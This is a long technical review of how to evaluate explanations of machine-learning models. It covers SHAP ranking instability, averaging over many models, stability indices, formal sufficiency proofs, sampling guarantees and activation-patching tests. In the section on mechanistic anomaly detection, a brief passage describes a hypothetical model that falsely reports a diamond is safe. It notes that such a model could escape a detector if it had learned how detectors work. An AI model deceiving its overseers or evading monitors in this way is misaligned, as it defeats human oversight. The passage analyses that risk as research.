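One such result concerns gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. If the first tree happens to use a, it captures much of the signal that a and b share, leaving less for b. Under the axioms, a's score is then 1/(1 − ρ²) times b's. This assumes that a feature's score is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, and that this number follows a particular formula. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.26, but the measured ratio of splits was between 1.3 and 2.5 in tests with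 four tree depths. Caraker and colleagues therefore describe their quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features was unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

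The paper's introduction presents the 68% as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes. The survey used a weaker criterion. It counted a dataset if any pair of features in the ranking was unstable, and datasets with more features have more pairs. The paper calls the 68% a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models would miss about two-thirds of the pairs whose true rate is right at the 10% threshold. But the same calculation implies that a pair with a true rate of 5% would be counted as unstable 7.5% of the time. A large dataset can have hundreds of correlated pairs, so the 68% could also be too high.

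In the tumour data, two measurements called "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%. Correlation alone doesn't cause this. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 flipped only 2% of the time, because one feature clearly mattered more.

Some of the measured instability arose because each seed also changed which tumours were in the test set. When the researchers kept the training and test data fixed, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102. Turning off all random sampling during training made every model identical, so no pairs were unstable. But training on different random 80% samples of the data, with the seed fixed, still made 45 pairs unstable. Fixing the seed therefore makes a ranking reproducible but no less dependent on which patients are in the data.

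### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, DASH, trains many models independently and averages their SHAP importances. Suppose the importance of feature a minus that of feature b is normally distributed across retrained models, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A single model then ranks b above a 31% of the time. Averaging over 25 models reduces the standard deviation to 2/√25 = 0.4, so the average ranks b above a only 0.6% of the time.

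If Δ is the mean difference and σ its standard deviation, keeping the chance of the wrong order below 5% takes about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models, which is 11 in this example. If Δ is zero, no number of models is enough, because the difference between the averages shrinks as models are added but each feature is still equally likely to come out ahead. DASH therefore needs a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error and treat the two features as tied if the result is below 1.96.

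They recommend averaging over at least 25 models to bring the flip rate below 1%, based on simulated data. In a second simulation, averages over 25 models still flipped 3% to 4% of the time, compared with 16% to 19% for single models. On credit card data from Taiwan, the flip rate averaged 4% across correlated pairs, but it was 16% for one pair of monthly bills.

For the perimeter and area of the tumours, the rate was still 30% with averages of 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but only 50 models existed, so every average used the same models. The formula implies that this pair needs about 120 models, and that independent averages of 50 would get the order wrong about 14% of the time.

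*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, reports that a version of DASH raised a stability score from 0.339 to 0.925 on the tumour data. On California house prices, where the rankings were already stable, the score rose only from 0.97 to 0.98. A single large model with as many trees as the whole ensemble gave the least reproducible scores of any method tested, including an ordinary single model. This suggests that the benefit comes from training the models independently rather than from having more trees.

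The drawbacks of averaging are that tied features get no order and the scores no longer describe the model in use. In the copying example, half of the models might read a and half b, so the averaged marginal scores would be 0.25 each. If the lender's actual model reads only a, the 0.25 for b is wrong for that model, and someone looking for the cause of a bad decision could waste time on b. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend also reporting that model's own scores, with a warning that they are unstable.

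### When the scores ought to change

Once sampling error is small, a change in the scores after retraining can reflect a real difference between the models. The two models in the linear example use x₁ and x₂ differently, and an explanation that didn't show this would be less faithful. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, use the term "model relativism" for the principle that equally good models should have different explanations if they work differently. A developer could then use the explanations to choose among these models, for example to avoid one that relies on a protected characteristic.

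They criticise tests that compare only the order and signs of an explanation's scores with those of a known answer, because such tests treat 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ and 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ alike, although the first model relies relatively more on x₁. Their own test, AXE, takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and tries to recover the model's prediction from cases with similar values of those features. An explanation scores higher when the recovery is more accurate. AXE uses only real cases, and in their experiments it detected every attempt to disguise a discriminatory model by changing its behaviour on artificial inputs. But it can't distinguish which of two identical features a model uses. If b always equals a, either one recovers the prediction equally well, so AXE would give full marks to an explanation that named the wrong one.

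The instability undermines claims that go beyond one model. It can be true that this model relies more on perimeter than on area even if the next model does the reverse. But one model's scores are not enough to show that perimeter is the better sign of cancer, or to support a refusal notice or fairness audit meant to hold for the lender's next model.

### Stable but useless

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a single scale for stability, the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI). They apply a small change, measure how far the explanation moves, and average this distance over many such changes to get the drift. The index is

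ERI = 1 / (1 + drift),

so a drift of 0 gives 1, a drift of 1 gives 0.5, and a drift of 9 gives 0.1. Separate versions cover noise in the input, redundant features, retraining, shifts in the data, and successive moments in time. For one fixed model, they also prove a lower bound on the index under limits on how fast the model's output and the explanation can change.

An index based on an ordinary distance depends on the units of the scores. If a lender reports scores in cents instead of dollars, a drift of 1 becomes 100 and the index falls from 0.5 to 0.01, although the explanation is equally stable. Distances that compare only the direction of the scores avoid this. Sengupta and colleagues found that the ranking of explanation methods changed little across three kinds of distance.

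They conclude that popular methods, including SHAP, often fail these tests, especially when features are redundant. Their main table supports this only weakly. One of SHAP's drift values is negative, which is impossible for an average distance. Their own method, MCIR, has a drift of zero by construction. On all three datasets in the table, random scores drifted less over time than SHAP's did.

A constant explanation, which gives the same scores for every input, has a perfect ERI whatever the model does. Sengupta and colleagues tested one by using its top features to predict an outcome, and compared it with gradient × input, which multiplies the model's slope for each feature by the feature's value:

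| Explanation | ERI over time | Share of variance predicted from its top features |
|---|---|---|
| Constant scores | 1.00 | 0% |
| Average scores, the same for every input | 1.00 | 23% |
| Gradient × input | 0.21 | 87% |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that an explanation must be reliable to be useful, but that reliability alone is not enough. The table supports the second claim but is evidence against the first, at least for stability over time, because the least stable explanation was by far the most useful. If a model relies on different features at different moments, a faithful explanation has to change as those features do.

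## Which statements about an explanation can be proved?

Deletion tests and stability indices give evidence about an explanation without guaranteeing anything. A few other measures do come with a proof. Each proof covers one kind of claim over a stated set of inputs:

| Claim | Inputs covered | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| These features guarantee the output | All permitted values of the other features | The permitted ranges cover the inputs that matter | NP-hard to check for a neural network |
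| These features usually give the output | A distribution of values for the other features | The distribution is the right one | Hundreds or thousands of model runs per feature set, with sampling |
| Revealing more features rarely changes the output | Random additions to a chosen set of features | A rule for masking the rest | The same |
| The model's accuracy is at least this high | A whole distribution of inputs | The computer does the arithmetic correctly | Lower with a better understanding of the model |
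| A simpler explanation errs somewhere | All possible inputs | Complexity means the length of the shortest program | None, but nobody can compute the complexity in general |

### Features that guarantee an output

An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the output. The analyst may limit the other features to a permitted range.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has both a steady job and a home. For an applicant with all three, the guarantor is sufficient for approval. The job and the home are also sufficient, but only together. Both sets are minimal, since removing any member would make the set insufficient, but the set containing only the guarantor is the smallest. An applicant whose explanation lists only "guarantor" can conclude that the guarantor was enough, but not that the lender ignores jobs.

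*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes the usual way to find a minimal set. A program starts with all the features, removes them one at a time, and puts a feature back if the rest are no longer sufficient. It ends with the job and the home if it tries removing the guarantor first, but with the guarantor alone if it tries that last. This method takes only one check per feature, but it may miss the smallest set.

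### How a verifier checks a network

A network with a single neuron can follow the lender's rule. It computes

h = max(0, 2 × guarantor + job + home − 1)

and approves if h is at least 1. The function max(0, z), called ReLU, is common in neural networks. It passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

To prove that the guarantor is sufficient, a verifier searches for a counterexample. It sets the guarantor to 1, lets the job and the home take any value from 0 to 1, and looks for an h below 1. There are two cases:

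- If the neuron is active, h = 1 + job + home, which is at least 1.
- If the neuron is inactive, 1 + job + home must be zero or less, which is impossible.

Neither case allows a counterexample, so the guarantor is sufficient.

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) does this for larger networks with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Each neuron has two possible cases, so 14 layers of 50 neurons have up to 2^700 combinations. The solver can rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently.

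New versions of the method speed up the search by giving the solver a list of which neurons are active for the input being explained. The solver can use this as a hint or hold some neurons in that state. Holding them makes the proof easier, but the proof then covers only inputs that leave those neurons in the same state, so the explanation has to include that condition. An earlier method without this help never finished on networks with more than four layers. The new versions did much better in tests with up to 14 layers, although some runs still exceeded the time limit of 10 to 15 minutes.

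These explanations are formulas that can relate several features to one another, which a list of fixed features can't do. They can also take up megabytes, so people need another program to make them readable.

### Faster proofs and larger networks

A verifier can save time by bounding the output instead of working through the cases. If it bounds each part of the model separately, it never certifies a false claim, but it can miss true ones. In an example from *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026), two parts of a model share a feature, and the prediction stays the same as long as their sum is positive. The parts are −2 and 3 if the feature is 0, and 3 and −2 if it is 1. The sum is always 1, so the feature can vary without changing the prediction. The verifier cannot certify this with separate bounds, because they have to allow for −2 from both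 parts, a total of −4.

An additive network sums one function per feature, so bounding each feature's effect separately loses no precision. Suppose the score is 10 points above the threshold, and varying each of four features could lower it by at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 points. The first three can vary together without changing the decision, because they lower the score by at most 7 points in total, so the fourth alone is the smallest sufficient set. Refaeli and colleagues prove that when each function can take several features, even if that number has a fixed limit, finding the smallest set takes exponentially many NP-hard checks in the worst case, under standard assumptions.

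*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds to free many pixels at once, then refines the result with an exact verifier where possible. The paper tests this on a handwritten-digit network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, allowing each pixel's brightness to change by up to 5% of its range. The explanations still contained 224 of the 784 pixels on average, compared with 280 from the exact verifier alone.

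The largest network Boumazouza and colleagues tested was ResNet-2B, which has five convolutional layers and two linear ones and classifies small colour photographs. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME took about 32 minutes per image and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. The average for the complete procedure was only 241, which is odd because its extra steps should only free more pixels. They believe these are the first formal explanations for such a complex network. The guarantee covers brightness changes of only up to 2/255, and the network was trained to resist changes of that size.

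Researchers have also tried to make the problem smaller. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) replaces the network with a smaller one, built so that any set of input features proved sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) replaces pixels with concepts that people can name. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) also finds sufficient and minimal sets of concepts, but its guarantee requires the layer it explains to be linear with bounded inputs. It leaves transformers, the type of network behind most language models, for future work. A proof about a concept also doesn't show that the network's version of the concept matches the human one.

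### Causal sufficiency

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) starts from the theory of actual causality instead of logic. It defines a sufficient causal explanation as a set of pixels that, when set to their actual values, produces the classification in every situation under consideration, provided no smaller subset does the same. Kelly and Chockler prove that if those situations include every possible input, the causal explanations are exactly the abductive ones.

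The proof assumes that the pixels don't influence one another, so "causal" here refers to the effect of a program's inputs on its output, not to causes in the world.

Deciding whether a set qualifies is intractable in general, so their tool, ReX, uses an approximation. It replaces all pixels outside the set with a single masking value, and takes about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50, a far larger network than ResNet-2B. Across three networks, its sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image. A set can pass this test without being abductive. In one example, ResNet50 recognised a ladybug from a small set of pixels with the rest masked, but classified the image as a newt after the researchers revealed a few more pixels of the same photograph.

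### Guarantees about impossible inputs

Refaeli and colleagues call the inputs that a proof must cover "admissible completions". A completion is admissible if its values are in the permitted domain, even if it is not causally admissible. The domain is often a box, which gives each feature a range and allows every combination of values within those ranges.

The lender's score is salary + 5 × balance − 225,000, and the refused applicant has a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000. The box allows salaries up to 120,000 and balances up to 50,000. Fixing the balance alone is not sufficient for refusal, because someone with the same balance and a salary of 110,000 would get the loan. Fixing the salary alone is not sufficient either, because someone with the same salary and a balance of 35,000 would get it. The explanation therefore has to contain both features.

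We now add the savings equation, balance = 0.3 × salary + U, and assume that U is always between −4,000 and 4,000. Everyone with a balance of 25,000 earns between 70,000 and 96,667, and the lender refuses them all. Everyone with a salary of 75,000 has a balance of at most 26,500, and the lender refuses them too, so either feature alone is now sufficient for the refusal.

A proof over the whole box also holds for the real people inside it, so including impossible inputs doesn't make a sufficient set wrong. It can make the set larger than necessary, or make a proof fail because of a person who couldn't exist.

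To restrict the proof to causally admissible inputs, an analyst needs the equations behind the causal graph, firm limits on the noise, and a list of permitted interventions. The graph's arrows alone are not enough. For example, if someone earning 110,000 is allowed to spend part of their savings on a car, a balance of 25,000 becomes possible again and fixing the balance is no longer sufficient. A linear savings equation is easy to add to a solver's constraints, but nobody has such equations for the pixels of a photograph. If the noise follows a bell curve, it has no firm limits, so almost any combination of inputs is possible, however unlikely.

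The restriction also changes what the explanation is about, because a sufficient set can then consist of a feature that the model never reads. If feature b always copies feature a, fixing b guarantees the output of a model that reads only a.

### Features that usually give the output

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that exact explanations are often too large for people to understand. A probabilistic explanation can be smaller because it only has to preserve the output with probability at least 1 − δ when the other features vary at random. In an example from *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), fixing two of a decision tree's three features guarantees the prediction, while fixing one of those two preserves it in 15 of 16 cases, which is enough when δ = 0.07. The 15/16 comes from counting all combinations of feature values equally, so it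 could be different in a real population.

Relaxing the guarantee from certainty to a probability makes minimal sets of features harder to find. Suppose a college gives one of three equally common grades in each of two independent subjects, and a model approves students who have the top grade in both or in neither. For a student with two top grades, an explanation must fix enough grades to make approval at least 50% likely. Fixing both makes approval certain, but fixing only one makes it 33% likely, so a program that tries removing one grade at a time keeps both. Yet fixing neither would meet the requirement, because the model approves 56% of all students. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) describes this problem. It cannot arise with exact sufficiency, because fixing more features never breaks an exact guarantee.

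### How many runs are enough?

An analyst can estimate the probability by sampling, which is what the popular method Anchors does, according to *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026). The analyst fixes the chosen features, draws the others at random N times, and records how often the output stays the same. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this share is off by more than ε:

chance of a larger error ≤ 2 × e^(−2Nε²).

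To keep this chance below α, it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires N = ln(40)/0.005 runs, which rounds up to 738. If the output stays the same in 97% of those runs, the analyst can certify with 95% confidence that it stays the same with a probability of at least 92%. Reducing the error to at most 0.01 takes 18,445 runs. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of features, although each run of a large network takes more compute.

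The formula applies to a feature set chosen before the sampling. If a program tests 1,000 sets and reports the best, some may look good by luck. One safe correction is to divide α by 1,000, which raises the number of runs for each set from 738 to 2,120.

### Certified stability

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, apply the same inequality to a kind of stability that doesn't involve retraining. They keep the highest-scoring quarter of an image's 196 patches, mask the rest, and test whether revealing a few more patches changes the prediction. In one example, a network recognised a loggerhead turtle from the patches that LIME selected, but predicted "coral reef" when three more were revealed.

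An explanation is hard-stable if no addition of up to r patches changes the prediction. With 49 patches visible and r = 3, there are 529,543 possible additions to check. Soft stability is the share of additions that leave the prediction unchanged, and testing 738 random additions is enough to estimate it to within 0.05. In this example, if soft stability is 95%, about 26,000 additions still change the prediction.

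Jin and colleagues also give a sampling test for hard stability. If 59 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, one can be 95% confident that at most 5% of additions would change it. Some additions could still change the prediction, so the test doesn't certify hard stability.

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) does rule out exceptions, but for a modified model. This model averages the original's outputs over many random masks, each of which keeps any given patch with probability λ. Revealing r more patches affects at most a fraction rλ of the masks, so no class's score can move by more than rλ. Suppose the top class leads by 0.8 and λ is 0.25. One extra patch can lower the top score by at most 0.25 and raise another by at most 0.25, which isn't enough to change the prediction, but two patches could change it. Even with the largest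 possible lead, 1, the guarantee covers at most 1/(2λ) patches, which is two here. A smaller λ extends the guarantee but makes the model less accurate.

Sampling let Jin and colleagues compare explanations of the original models at much larger values of r. LIME and SHAP selected more stable sets of patches than gradient-based methods, though the differences were less clear for a language model. But Jin and colleagues define stability by comparing each prediction with the one for the masked image, not the original image. A set of patches can therefore be perfectly stable even if the network labels the masked image "coral reef" and the full photograph "turtle".

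### Proofs that use the mechanism

Understanding how a model works can also help prove how well it performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models were right an average of 99.92% of the time.

The researchers studied the internal weights and found that the models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Each increase of one multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 12 times as much attention as 48. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

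Someone who knows none of this can still prove the accuracy by running all 16,777,216 possible inputs. Knowing the mechanism allows much shorter proofs, but they guarantee less:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's three main paths separately | 2^25, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use more detail about how the paths work | 2^21, about 2 million | 70.2% |

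The proofs assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but not make it false. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof of the same accuracy, or a higher guaranteed accuracy from a proof of the same length. Explanations can therefore be scored by proof length and guaranteed accuracy. Both measures are necessary, because a one-line proof can always show that accuracy is at least 0%. Across 102 ways of constructing the proofs, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

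A good explanation can still give a weak guarantee. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points, and each part of the model that nobody understands could reduce that lead by up to 3. The proof works with three such parts, because the worst possible loss is 9, but it fails with four, where the worst loss is 12, even if their effects nearly always cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained noise as a key obstacle, and it is likely to be worse in larger models with more parts.

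*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a general test of the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) applies a related idea to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite another model's internal activity using a small number of active features. Its certificate uses the autoencoder's features to bound a language model's prediction error. Testing the model directly on fresh data usually gives a tighter bound but provides no information about the autoencoder. If the bound obtained through the features is better than trivial, the features preserve enough of the model's behaviour to support it. This guarantee is statistical, whereas Gross and colleagues' proofs cover every input.

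### Why a simpler explanation must err somewhere

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a function g that stands in for the model f. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Rao proves that if K(g) < K(f), then g and f differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function and have the same complexity.

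With ten yes/no features, there are 1,024 possible inputs and 2^1,024 possible yes/no rules, but fewer than 2^101 programs of at most 100 bits. Almost all of these rules therefore have no exact explanation that short. Training doesn't pick rules at random, though, so this count is weak evidence about any particular model.

Rao also shows that, for functions with a limited slope, the complexity an explanation needs to reach a given accuracy can grow exponentially with the number of features. Explanations that cover only a small region can be much simpler.

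The theorem doesn't show how large the error is or where it occurs. The explanation might be wrong on only one input in a billion. K(f) can also be small for a large network, since a network with a million weights might compute only the lender's formula. No general method can calculate K, so we usually can't tell how much shorter an exact explanation could be. Even a short program can be hard for people to understand.

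The error may also fall only on inputs that never occur. In the earlier copying example, g = a is simpler than f = 101a − 100b, but its average error over real cases is zero.

The theorem also applies only to explanations meant to reproduce the whole model. The explanation "The guarantor was enough for approval" is much simpler than most lending models but can still be exactly true, because it doesn't specify what the model does with applicants who have no guarantor.

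## Do the measures reveal a model's internal reasoning?

The explanation "The guarantor was enough for approval" can be exactly true of a lending model without showing how the model reached its decision. Programs A and B from earlier computed the same function by different steps, so a measure can support claims about a model's reasoning only if its value depends on the model's steps as well as on the result.

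### One function, two programs

In the earlier loan example, applicants with a steady job and a home score 60, those with only a job score 30, those with only a home score 20, and those with neither score 10. Program C first works out whether the applicant has both (1 for yes, 0 for no), and then computes

10 + 20 × job + 10 × home + 20 × both.

Program D works out whether the applicant has exactly one of the two. Call this value "single". It then computes

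10 + 30 × job + 20 × home − 10 × single.

For an applicant with both, program C adds 10 + 20 + 10 + 20 and program D adds 10 + 30 + 20, so each program gives a score of 60. The programs also give the same scores to the other three kinds of applicant. But program C gives a bonus for having both, while program D takes points off for having only one.

SHAP scores, Sobol indices, deletion tests and proofs that some features guarantee an output are therefore the same for C and D. llmSHAP's scores for parts of a prompt have the same limitation. A tester could infer the steps from such scores only with outside information, for example that the developers always use bonuses and never penalties.

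Some variance shares differ between formulas that agree on all real data. In Gao and Zhao's example, a variable scored 0 in one formula and 1 in the other. But those formulas are different functions, because they give different outputs on combinations of inputs that never occur, whereas C and D agree on every possible applicant.

### Do gradients escape the argument?

The argument doesn't necessarily apply to methods that use a network's internals, but it still applies to those that use only the gradient of the output with respect to the input. This gradient is the slope of the function, so two programs that compute the same smooth function have the same gradients. Integrated Gradients therefore can't distinguish them either.

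Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network, can sometimes reveal a model's internal reasoning. Suppose a lender uses the larger of two household incomes, and the applicant earns 30,000 and their partner 10,000. One program starts with the applicant's income and adds any amount by which the partner's is higher. Another starts with the partner's income and adds any amount by which the applicant's is higher. Both return 30,000, and in both the slope of the output is 1 with respect to the applicant's income and 0 with respect to the partner's.

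One version of LRP passes each unit's share back only to the inputs that raised it. In the first program, it assigns all 30,000 to the applicant's income. In the second, it assigns the 10,000 that the program started with to the partner's income and the other 20,000 to the applicant's. These scores do follow each program's steps, but they would be unhelpful to someone comparing how two lenders treat the same household, because the scores differ even though the lenders treat it identically.

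Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object to gradients for a different reason. They argue that a network doesn't build its prediction out of gradients, so gradients are by-products of the computation and it is unclear why they should count as importance. They want explanations that directly construct the prediction. For each input, their networks, called PiNets, produce one coefficient per feature, multiply each feature by its coefficient, and add up the results to get the prediction.

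The coefficients always add up to the output because the network computes the output by summing them. But another black box produces the coefficients. For an applicant with both a job and a home, 10 + 30 + 20 and 10 + 50 + 0 both equal exactly 60.

Lobet and Chiaromonte's tests show that the sum guarantees little. They trained several PiNets to classify images of simple shapes for which they knew the relevant pixels. One variant, with a very simple component for producing coefficients, classified the images accurately, but its coefficients located the relevant pixels hardly better than chance. They suspect that it computed the answer early and then produced coefficients to match. Variants with a better-suited component located the pixels much better, and before any tuning of the heatmaps they beat Grad-CAM, a popular gradient-based method. After tuning, PiNets matched Grad-CAM only with extra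 training techniques.

### Scores for hidden units

Hidden units lie between a network's inputs and its output, and their values on a given input are called activations. Counterfactual explainability, which redraws the intrinsic noise of chosen variables, seems well suited to hidden units because the network's connections define the causal graph.

Gao and Zhao illustrate this with a small network in which three inputs feed two hidden units. Each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs and adds its own random noise. The output is a weighted sum of the two units. Gao and Zhao compute the scores, shrink the hidden units' noise to a sixth of its original size, and compute the scores again.

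The effect is easiest to calculate with one input and one hidden unit. Suppose the unit's value is x² + e, where x is the input, e is noise, and the two are independent and standard normal. The output repeats the unit's value. The variance of x² is 2 and the variance of e is 1, so the input scores 2/3 and the hidden unit 1/3. If the standard deviation of the noise falls to 1/6, the unit's score falls to 1/73, or 1.4%. With no noise, the unit scores zero.

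Ordinary networks have no such noise, so every hidden unit in them scores zero, including this one, even though the output depends only on it. The zero is correct because the measure tracks where the variation in the output comes from. All of it comes from the input, and the unit only passes it on, like the reposted video in the earlier example.

One exception is dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) treats a network as a causal model in which outside variation comes only from the input and from added randomness such as dropout. An analyst could leave dropout on to give hidden units some noise, but the score would then largely reflect the dropout rate. If the unit in the example has no other noise, its score is 0.14 at a dropout rate of 10% and 0.6 at a rate of 50%, even though the weights are the same.

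A better fix is to redraw the unit's value instead of its noise. We run the network on another random input, copy the unit's activation from that run into the original run, and see how much the output changes. The hidden unit above then scores 1. This measure also distinguishes the two loan programs, since redrawing "both" accounts for 21% of the output's variance in program C, while redrawing "single" accounts for 7% in program D.

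### Computations that always give the same answer

Even redrawing a value misses a computation whose result never varies in the test data. Suppose the lender's software also adds 1,000 points if an application contains a certain code. None of the 10,000 test applications contains the code, so the check for it returns "no" every time. The check accounts for none of the variance, and copying its result from one applicant to another changes nothing, so an explanation that leaves it out would look complete.

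A tester who finds the check inside the program can set it to "yes" by hand and see the score jump. But the tester has to know where to look, and a large network has too many units and combinations of units to try them all.

The same gap can be useful for mechanistic anomaly detection, a proposal for noticing when a model produces an output for unusual reasons. Researchers would first explain the model's behaviour on trusted inputs, then flag any new output that this explanation can't account for.

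Suppose a model reports whether a diamond is still in a vault. Part of its computation determines whether to report truthfully, and this part outputs "yes" on every trusted input. An explanation can replace this part with a fixed "yes" and still account for all the variation on those inputs. If the part outputs "no" on a new input and the model falsely reports that the diamond is safe, the explanation can't reproduce the report, so the detector flags it. A fuller explanation that included this part would account for the false report too, so the detector would miss it.

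This argument depends on the result being constant. If the computation also caused small variations in the trusted outputs, perhaps because the model had learned how such detectors work, the explanation would have to include it. Harmless but rare computations would also cause false alarms. The argument also relies on a precise notion of a good explanation, which its proponents had not worked out when they made it.

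### Swapping internal values

Activation patching is the most direct way to test a particular part of a network. It has three steps:

1. Run the network on one input and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second input that gives a different output.
3. Repeat the second run with one activation copied from the first, and measure how much of the difference in output this restores.

Suppose the first applicant has both a job and a home, with a score of 60. The table shows the result of copying "both" in program C or "single" in program D.

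| Second applicant | Score | After copying "both" (program C) | After copying "single" (program D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 30 (40% restored) | 10 (0%) |
| Job only | 30 | 50 (67%) | 40 (33%) |
| Home only | 20 | 40 (50%) | 30 (25%) |

Patching distinguishes the programs in every row, but the percentages depend heavily on the second applicant. Someone who compared only with applicants who have neither would conclude that "single" does nothing in program D. A patching result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the researchers paired.

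An interchange intervention tests a whole hypothesis about the steps a network follows. Researchers write a simple program they think the network follows, replace an intermediate value in both with the corresponding value from another input, and check whether the outputs agree.

Suppose the lender's software follows program D and a certain unit holds "single", but they think the software follows program C and the unit holds "both". Of the 16 ways to pick a first and a second applicant from the four kinds, their hypothesis predicts the right score in 6, or 37.5%, while a correct hypothesis would get 100%. In all 6, the copied value was the same as the one it replaced, so those swaps didn't test the hypothesis.

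If the researchers see only whether the applicant is approved, which takes a score of at least 45, the false hypothesis is right in 12 of the 16 cases. An explanation that gets the mechanism wrong can therefore still reach 75% agreement. It would help to report how well an obviously false hypothesis does on the same swaps.

### How much of the behaviour does an explanation recover?

A circuit is a small part of a network that is thought to produce a particular behaviour. To test one, researchers keep the circuit intact, replace the activations everywhere else, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

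Causal scrubbing extends this to detailed hypotheses about what each part of the network does. If the hypothesis implies that two inputs are equivalent for a certain part, the tester may swap that part's activations between them. If a part doesn't matter at all, its activation can come from any input. The tester makes all the swaps that the hypothesis permits, choosing the inputs at random, and measures the resulting loss (the average error). The usual summary is

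share of loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − random loss) / (model's loss − random loss),

where the random loss is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, and one that claims the output has nothing to do with the input scores 0%.

Suppose the correct answer is the loan score itself and the loss is the squared error. The model's own loss is then 0, and the random loss is 700, twice the variance. These are the results for three hypotheses:

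| Hypothesis | Program | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both" doesn't matter | C | 150 | 79% |
| "Single" doesn't matter | D | 50 | 93% |
| The home doesn't matter | C or D | 250 | 64% |

The 64% is exactly the job's lower Sobol index. Scrubbing an input only repeats a variance calculation and can't distinguish C from D. Only swapping intermediate values adds information about the steps.

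The value "single" changes the score of half the applicants, and without it program D gives them the wrong score. The false hypothesis still scores 93% because these errors are small compared with the total variation.

A hypothesis can even recover 100% of the loss and still be wrong about individual inputs. Suppose a network should compute x₁² + x₂², but has only one unit and computes (x₁ + x₂)² instead. Its error is the extra term 2x₁x₂. If the hypothesis labels this term as unexplained noise, the tester replaces it with the same term from another random input. When x₁ and x₂ are independent, average zero and have a variance of 1, the average squared error is 4 before and after the replacement. But when x₁ is 0, the real network makes no error and the scrubbed one usually does. The measure compares averages, so it can't detect that the errors now fall on different inputs.

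Vague hypotheses also score well. The hypothesis "the network computes the loan score" recovers 100% because it permits no swaps inside the network. A high percentage is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis is specific.

### When edits mislead

As with deleted features, the result of an edit depends on the replacement value, and zeros or averages can put the network in a state it has never been in.

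A network trained with dropout can learn to switch to a backup component whenever the main component's value is exactly zero. A tester who sets the main component to zero then sees almost no change and concludes that the component does nothing. If the tester instead replaces its value with one copied from another input, the backup stays off, the network uses the wrong value, and performance drops. For this reason, causal scrubbing uses copied values rather than zeros or averages.

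Even with copied values, replacing one of two components may change nothing if either is enough to produce the output, just as deleting the job changed nothing for the applicant with a guarantor.

A more basic problem is that one network can fit several accounts of its steps. In program D, "both" is always equal to

(job + home − single) / 2.

A probe, a simple model trained to read some quantity from activations, would therefore find "both" in program D every time, although D never computes it. Editing values can mislead a tester in the same way. Suppose an applicant has a job and a home, and we want to switch "both" from 1 to 0 in program D without changing either. The formula requires raising "single" from 0 to 2. The score then falls to 40, exactly as it would if we switched off "both" in program C. So a tester who may edit any combination of values can make D look like C.

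The tell-tale sign is that "single" is never 2 in normal use. Such signs are much harder to spot in a real network, which has thousands of activations that can take almost any value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found the problem in networks so small that every possible explanation could be listed. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could fit several interpretations.

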